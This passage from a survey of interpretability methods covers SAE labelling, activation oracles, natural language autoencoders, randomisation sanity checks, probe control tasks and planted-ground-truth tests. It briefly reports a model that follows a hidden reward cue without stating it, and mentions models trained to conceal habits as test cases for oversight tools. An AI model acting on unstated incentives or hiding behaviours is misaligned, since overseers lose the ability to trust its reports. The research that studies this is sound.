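4. They draw an edge from each feature to the later features it affects. Its strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input.
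5. They remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour.

Adding the errors guarantees the exact match in step 3, so the match is not evidence that the replacement works like the original. The graph does not explain where those errors come from. It shows what information moved between words, but not why the attention step moved it. For example, when the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it influenced the answer through attention.

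Researchers check a graph by changing features in the original model. The graph for 36 + 59 had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The results support the two separate paths but not a full account of the arithmetic.

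Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers label and group the features by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues found no good enough automated way to group them. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method.

### Labels written by a language model

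People cannot label 73,728 dictionary entries by hand, so language models do most of the labeling. OpenAI researchers first automated the task in 2023, for neurons in GPT-2. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes a version in which one language model writes a label for an entry. A second model then predicts, from the label alone, whether the entry will be active on new passages. The label's score depends on how often these predictions are right.

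In *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, read 20 snippets that activated an entry and wrote a label describing their common theme. It then had to match the label to one of five snippets, and succeeded 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The labels contained real information, but the failures could have come from bad labels or from the model's inability to apply good ones.

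A label can also predict when an entry is active without describing what the entry does. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to write labels, and scores each label on how well it describes both the inputs that activate the entry and the entry's effect on the output.

### Models that describe activations

Other tools skip the dictionary and use a language model to describe the activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the program adds an activation vector v from the model under study to the oracle's own activations h:

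h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. Dividing by it leaves only the vector's direction, so the oracle's output cannot include anything the model encodes in the length.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about instructions given to the model, yes/no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after the activations. In use, the oracle is asked questions whose answers nobody knows. It often guesses, and it was not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's failure to report a concept is also not reliable evidence that the concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to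 report particular concepts present in the activations.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can learn without known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², so an NLA resembles an SAE with English text in place of the list z.

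This loss does not require the text to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude, which they asked to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this style, so the style of the descriptions partly reflects Claude's idea of what a model's thoughts look like.

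The reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage and 60% to 80% after full training. The descriptions still contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions were also right more often.

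Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by using another language model to reward true statements and penalise false ones. They did this only briefly at the end of training, because longer use made the descriptions vague. They also found that more training can make an NLA less useful. On two of their tests, one for when a book was written and one for the method used to solve a maths problem, scores rose at first and then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

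NLAs take a lot of compute because they produce about 500 tokens of text for each activation vector, but they do not always have to be retrained. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained for one model works almost as well on lightly fine-tuned versions of it.

### A model's own account

The easiest description to get is the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Later steps can draw on this text, so it may be part of how the model reaches its answer, but the model can also use information that it never writes down. In a toy example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although small changes to the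 prompt could alter this behaviour.

Training may improve models' accounts of their own behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran thousands of experiments in which they edited a prompt and measured whether a model's behaviour changed. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained on these experiments became better at predicting which edits would change their own answers, even on prompts from a new source. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

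### Following one label through the chain

Researchers reported a feature for legal terminology, among others, in early work on SAEs. Suppose a website labels an entry in an SAE's dictionary "legal text", with a score of 90%. That claim has passed through several steps, and each could have introduced an error.

The first step is to record activations. The model actually computes these numbers, but a researcher chooses which layer and texts they come from. The model may represent legal text more clearly at another layer, and the SAE is unlikely to learn much about contracts from a collection that contains few of them.

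The SAE then splits the activations into entries. One entry may combine legal text with something else, or it may cover only contracts while another covers court rulings. The part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild may also contain some information about law.

Next, a language model reads passages that activate the entry, usually strongly, and writes the label. Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations often mix several meanings, so the strongest examples can make an entry look more specific than it is. If all the examples come from contracts, the labels "legal text", "contracts" and "formal words such as 'hereby'" fit them equally well.

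Scoring may not reveal the difference. Suppose the entry labeled "legal text" actually responds to words like "hereby", and the test has 50 passages that activate it and 50 that do not. If 45 of the first group and 5 of the second are legal, predictions based on the label are right for 90 of the 100 passages. In ordinary text, however, the entry might be active in only one passage in a thousand. Among 100,000 passages, 100 would activate it, 90 of them legal. If a tenth of the other 99,900 are also legal, there are 10,080 legal passages, and fewer than 1% of them activate the entry. The label would also fail on a wedding invitation that uses "hereby". Using the same language model to write and score labels, as in the Llama example, adds the risk that it misreads a passage the same way both times.

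In the last step, a reader sees two words and a percentage score. They might conclude that the model relies on this entry when it gives legal advice, but the score only measures when the entry is active.

### Tools as objects to interpret

The SAE, the labelling model and the scoring model in this chain are all trained networks. To find out why the label is "legal text" and not "contracts", someone would have to explain the labelling model, which may be larger than the model under study. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

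Using a model to describe a network's activations in words takes fewer steps but hides more of the process. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this model, the verbalizer, a black box because nobody can tell which part of an activation vector led to a given statement. The verbalizer might also infer things that the vector does not contain.

Li and colleagues showed that earlier describing models, which are trained to describe another model's activations, can answer from their own knowledge instead. They trained a describing model on facts about invented people, then had it answer questions from the activations of a model that had never encountered those people. One version still named the right favourite food 45% of the time, so it was drawing on its own knowledge. On standard factual tests, a trained describing model for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, the same as a model that saw only the original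 text, so those tests could not show that the descriptions contained anything from inside Llama.

### Does a tool have to be transparent?

One reply to these concerns is that people don't need to understand a tool if they can test its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view. It treats an explanation as a surrogate for the network that should give correct answers to chosen questions about it, including what would happen if part of the network changed.

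Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had decided the user was not a native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. These examples support the explanation regardless of how the verbalizer works.

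The reply depends on a test that is independent of the tool, and reconstructing the activation vector from the tool's text is a poor one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a text can contain enough information to identify a vector while describing it wrongly. If the verbalizer wrote "penguins" for every passage about tax law, the reconstructor could learn to turn "penguins" into the right vector.

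Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them and translating them into French, which barely worsened reconstruction. This makes a code that depends on exact wording unlikely, but a false claim would survive translation and could still help the reconstructor. Deleting a single true claim worsened reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the passage worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim, which suggests that some false claims do help to identify the vector. The differences were too noisy to judge individual claims.

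Predicting behaviour is a more independent test. In their prompt-editing experiments, Karvonen and colleagues also gave a language model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or a labelled SAE did not improve its predictions. The NLA's descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but included a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

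Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about how a model would respond to a different prompt, in which case no tool that only reads activations could do well. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a behaviour. A tool's success at finding a hidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it can explain what caused an ordinary one.

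## Does the explanation change when the model is randomised?

People can test whether an explanation depends on the network at all, even if they don't know enough about how the network works to judge whether the explanation is correct. They replace the network's weights with random numbers and run the explanation tool again. The scrambled network has learned nothing, so if the tool returns the same explanation, that explanation did not describe anything the original network had learned. Researchers call the scrambled network a null model, meaning a system known to lack what the tool is meant to detect.

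### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests based on this idea for methods that highlight the important pixels in a picture.

In the weight test, they compared each method's maps for a trained network before and after randomising its weights. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, and in a separate run randomised one layer at a time. They ran the test mainly on Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

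In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training pictures. Such a network can only memorise the labels. If its map for a new picture matches the map from a properly trained network, the map cannot be showing how pictures relate to labels. In their example, the pictures are CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation stayed the same, a doctor could not learn from it how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

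Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM is the combined map that highlighted the stripes of a tiger cat in an earlier section. Those stripes may have come from the photograph rather than from anything the network had learned about tiger cats.

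### Maps that follow the picture

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backprop. Someone who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the network classified the image as a bird can easily mistake the outline for the reason for that classification.

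A very simple network shows how edges can get into a map. It slides one 3 × 3 filter across the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter results were positive. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at an edge. The edges therefore show up even if the filter contains random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

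Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result because it multiplies an averaged gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. Suppose a picture has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, the baseline is black (zero), and the model is linear:

| | Weights | Attributions | Sizes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2, −1, 3, −2 | 0, 0, 3, −2 | 0, 0, 3, 2 |
| Random model | 1, 2, −2, 1 | 0, 0, −2, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 1 |

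Both maps leave the black pixels blank and highlight the other two, with the same one highlighted more strongly. But every non-zero value has the opposite sign, so a pixel that counted for the answer now counts against it. After several steps of randomising Inception v3, people could still make out the bird in the Integrated Gradients map. The correlation between the original and new rankings stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but fell to zero almost at once when they kept them.

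Whether Integrated Gradients passes therefore depends on how its maps are drawn and compared. Grad-CAM's result also depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues counted it as passing, but on one of their measures its maps for Inception v3 scored about as high as those of the two methods that failed.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures had biased the results. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a random network's map may highlight it, just as the correct map for a trained network does. The two maps would then be similar because of the picture, and their similarity would not help to judge the method. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object.

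They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of an image than a random one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained the network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify what was added and another to classify the digit. They also joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. On all these tasks, Guided Backprop gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks, and so did the plain gradient. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both.

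Guided Backprop therefore does depend on a network's weights, although the 2018 results suggested otherwise. However, its maps of ordinary photographs with one central object still can't be used to tell a trained network from a random one, and many users have photographs like these. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but they worry that this requirement is so weak that most methods would pass a proper test of it.

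Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the way researchers compare maps. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), and a low value between the original and randomised maps counts as a good result. For two patches with the same average brightness, it equals

SSIM = (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. If a method's two maps share some structure, with a covariance of 0.6, the index is 1.21/2.01, or about 0.60. A method that ignores the network and draws fresh random noise each time has a covariance of zero, and its index is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. The useless method gets the better result. Binder and colleagues proved that, if the covariance cannot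 be negative, no method can be expected to do better than uncorrelated noise. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradient maps do so well.

Their other objection is that randomising only some of a network's layers should not completely change a faithful explanation. If the early layers do not respond to a pixel, the later layers cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map must leave that pixel blank both before and after the later layers are randomised. In the photographs Binder and colleagues tested, for example, areas of grass, skin and lake surface stayed irrelevant. Some networks also have shortcuts that carry activations around a layer. When they randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should have changed only partly.

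This objection is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But a method still fails the test if its maps stay the same when all the layers are random, as Guided Backprop's did on ordinary photographs. Binder and colleagues also tested the maps by blurring parts of the picture, a kind of test covered in a later section. Guided Backprop did better there than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it does badly in the weight test.

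Researchers continued to use the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), for example, applied both to networks that locate and name objects in a picture.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe may learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network's activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this by giving the probe a second task that the network cannot have learned.

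Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word the same random label everywhere it appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Since no rule connects words to these labels, the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

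| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one learns random labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding which other word in a sentence each word depends on, a probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the most common way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

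Selectivity can also change how we interpret a comparison with a random network. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained layer that received the same word embeddings, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Accuracy alone would suggest that training contributed almost nothing. The untrained layer passes on each word's identity, from which a probe can usually guess the part of speech. Identity was harder to recover from the trained layer, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must have relied on something the network had learned.

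*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule then scores worse even if it ends up accurate, and researchers do not have to tune its size.

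*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which the control task gave a misleading result. Its method prompts the language model to do the labelling itself. This scored 74.48% on the random labels, so it looked like the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang assume that success on random labels comes only from the probe, but here the language model's own abilities may have contributed.

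Barez and colleagues' 2026 review still presents selectivity as a check on probes, and researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model has to answer directly, and trains probes to predict which copies will help. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had learned more than position.

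### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. They randomised all the weights in some versions and kept the trained word embeddings in others. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

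For each SAE, they sampled 100 dictionary entries. A language model wrote a label for each entry, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the entry. In the larger models, labels from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Only the control with fresh noise fell to around chance.

The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A layer with random weights still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find an entry for the word "hereby" in a network that has never been trained. The label "the word 'hereby'" would then be correct and score well. When a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix W, an input that is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, produces the output Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of new directions with the same few coefficients z. In toy experiments,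 random layers with a ReLU also preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it.

Heap and colleagues tested whether the entries from random and trained networks differed in kind by measuring how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. This measure showed a difference that the standard label score did not detect. In the random networks, entries mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties.

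The result has exceptions. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random networks in the smallest models, and they cite earlier work in which label scores did separate the two in single-layer models. SAEs also did considerably better on trained chess models than on random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, do not stand out in the input the way single words do. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average label score is not enough to show that SAEs have found something the model learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

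### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Alongside ordinary SAEs, they trained three restricted versions on the same 500 million tokens:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting direction has to stay at or above 0.8, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
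- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, which largely determines in advance what activates each entry. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the usual scores reflect learned features, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher than the restricted versions. In the main results, the restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Interpretability is the average label score described in the previous section. Sparse probing measures how well the single best entry predicts a concept such as sentiment. In causal editing, researchers replace some of the SAE's entries for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

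No single restricted version achieved all three results. The table gives the scores for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary and restricted SAEs 30 times on each measure, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the tests could easily have missed small differences.

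The editing scores also make the edits look more effective than they are. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. On Llama, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. The frozen decoder's 0.554 in the table is therefore close to no effect, and only the soft-frozen version matches the ordinary SAE.

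The soft-frozen version, however, has considerable room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the restricted dictionary has practically no chance of containing a given true feature exactly, but its entries can still move much closer to one. When they raised the minimum cosine to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible cosine to a perpendicular direction from 0.6 to about 0.3, variance explained fell to 0.691, probing to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

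The frozen decoder also reflected something about the model, because for the reported results its random directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues present it that way too. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three restricted versions alongside it and report the gap on each measure.

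### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested each of the scan's many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

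*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and summarised each layer's activations in a set of numbers. Several of these numbers correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, although the network had learned nothing. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they say the correlations would probably not be significant after that correction.

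A probe on the random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and a correction for multiple tests does not deal with that. Reviews that contain "awful" tend to be negative, and a random network passes on enough about the words for a probe to use. The finding is real, but it is about the text. The paper therefore proposes comparing a result with the results from many random networks instead of with chance:

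p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of null models, and the score can be a probe's accuracy, a circuit's fidelity or any other measure of how well an explanation fits. If none of 20 random networks scores at least as high as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of them does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.0099.

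The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks as null models for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The null models kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the last layer. The model had learned something about geography, but much of what a probe could find was already in the embeddings.

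### Choosing what to randomise

A comparison with a null model shows the effect of whatever the researcher randomised, so its meaning depends on what stays the same:

| Randomised | Kept | What a better score for the real system suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All the network's weights | architecture and input text | Training contributed something |
| All weights except the embeddings | trained embeddings as well | The trained layers add to the embeddings |
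| A probe's labels | the network and its activations | The probe did more than memorise |
| Each token's embedding, every time it appears | the trained weights | The result depends on consistent inputs |
| Parts of the tool | the network | Training the tool contributed something |

A random network can be too strong a baseline because its architecture and its input both have structure. Adebayo and colleagues point out that networks with random starting weights can learn to remove noise from a picture using that picture alone. The comparison measures only what training added, so if a trained network does no better than a random one on parts of speech, the information may still be present in both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack this information.

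A random network can also be too weak a baseline, because it may differ from a trained one in ways that have nothing to do with the explanation. For example, training changes the size of the weights. Heap and colleagues found that networks at the very start of training resembled trained networks less closely than did networks whose random weights had the same average size and spread as the trained weights. A score sensitive to weight size could therefore separate a trained network from an untrained one without reflecting anything the network has learned. Partly trained networks are a harder comparison, since they share more of these incidental properties with trained ones.

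Passing the test, even against a well-chosen baseline, shows only that the explanation depends on what the network learned. A program that drew the gradient map for "cat" and labelled it "dog" would pass the weight test as easily as a correct one. The housing probe from the previous section could also score higher on the trained loan model than on every randomised version, although the model never uses housing status. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing false findings "a low bar" and argues that the harder problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network.

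## Do the tools find what is known to be there?

To check whether an explanation is correct, researchers need a model whose answer they already know. They can build a fact into a model, such as a cue it must rely on or a habit it conceals, and see whether a tool finds it. They call such a fact planted ground truth. The tests range from made-up lists of numbers to large language models with secret habits. The artificial tests have the most certain answers but resemble ordinary models the least.

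### Activations made from known features

Korznikov and colleagues, who compared SAEs with partly random versions, also tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated these as the true features. Each activation vector x was a sum of a few of them:

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. On average, 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had ideal settings, with exactly 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active ones. Korznikov and colleagues then checked whether each true feature had a cosine above 0.8 with its nearest dictionary entry.

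When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%.

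Common features account for most of the variance, which partly explains the second result. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% make up about 99%. An SAE therefore gains little by learning the rest, and the designs recovered mainly the common ones.

Frequency can't explain the first result, but an SAE's ability to rebuild a vector from the wrong directions might. Suppose a true feature points east, and the dictionary has one arrow 40 degrees north of it and another 40 degrees south. Scaling each arrow by about 0.65 and adding them can rebuild the feature exactly, because the northward and southward parts cancel. Yet each arrow has a cosine of only 0.77 with the feature, so neither counts as a match. One wrong arrow can also replace two right ones. If two features are at right angles, an arrow halfway between them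 rebuilds their sum exactly, although its cosine with each is only 0.71.

TopK must use the same number of entries for every vector, while BatchTopK only has to reach that number on average. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule leaves less room for such substitutes. TopK's near-perfect score also shows that the first task was solvable. But on a real language model, partly random versions of TopK were competitive with the fully trained one.

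A single counterexample refutes the idea that good reconstruction guarantees recovery of the true features, but the experiment does not estimate how many features SAEs recover in a real model, where features are neither random nor independent. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. With 100 active entries, BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest entry was only 0.49.

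### Pictures with a planted cue

For image classifiers, researchers usually plant a cue in the training pictures. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network classified 97% of empty backgrounds correctly, so it had learned the cue. The researchers then used the structural similarity index to compare the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the right answer.

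The strict version gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The looser version weights the background by the method's own map for the same background without an animal. Every method scored at least 0.78 on the looser version, which Adebayo and colleagues took as evidence that the methods had found the cue. Most scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the strict version. VarGrad, a gradient variant, scored only 0.075 on the strict version, despite scoring 0.98 on the looser one. Because the looser version partly compares a method with itself, a high score on it is weak evidence that the method found the cue.

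In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained on these pictures could also classify the animals without the backgrounds, so a correct map might highlight both the animal and the background.

They designed a test in which the network must use the cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned labels at random, so nothing in the original pictures could predict the labels. They then altered part of every picture with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that ignores the alteration can expect to be right only half the time, so one with over 95% accuracy must be using it. The right answer must also include places where a cue is missing. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, a network can recognise the second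 class by the empty top edge.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 such networks, of which 70 passed 95% accuracy, and measured how much of each map's total attribution fell inside the altered region. That share should have been close to 100%, because pixels outside the region could not predict the label, but none of the five methods consistently came near it. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would have scored 40%.

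These tests ask whether a map highlights a cue that the network uses. A useful map must also leave the cue blank when the network ignores it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both by adding a hospital tag to X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it switched more than 85% of other pictures to the tag's class, and as ignoring it if it switched fewer than 10%. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged pictures matched a map of the tag alone:

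| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog photographs, network relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog photographs, network ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Guided Backprop was best at finding the tag when the network used it, but it also gave the strongest false positives. For dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it than when the network used it. So a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a network relies on it. When the cue was a blurred background, all four methods performed poorly, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

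A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods do not reliably expose the problem in that case. This is partly an inherent limit of local explanations, since a faithful map of an untagged picture cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations when the cue is unknown, and argues that some methods may be able to detect the cue.

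### Networks compiled from programs

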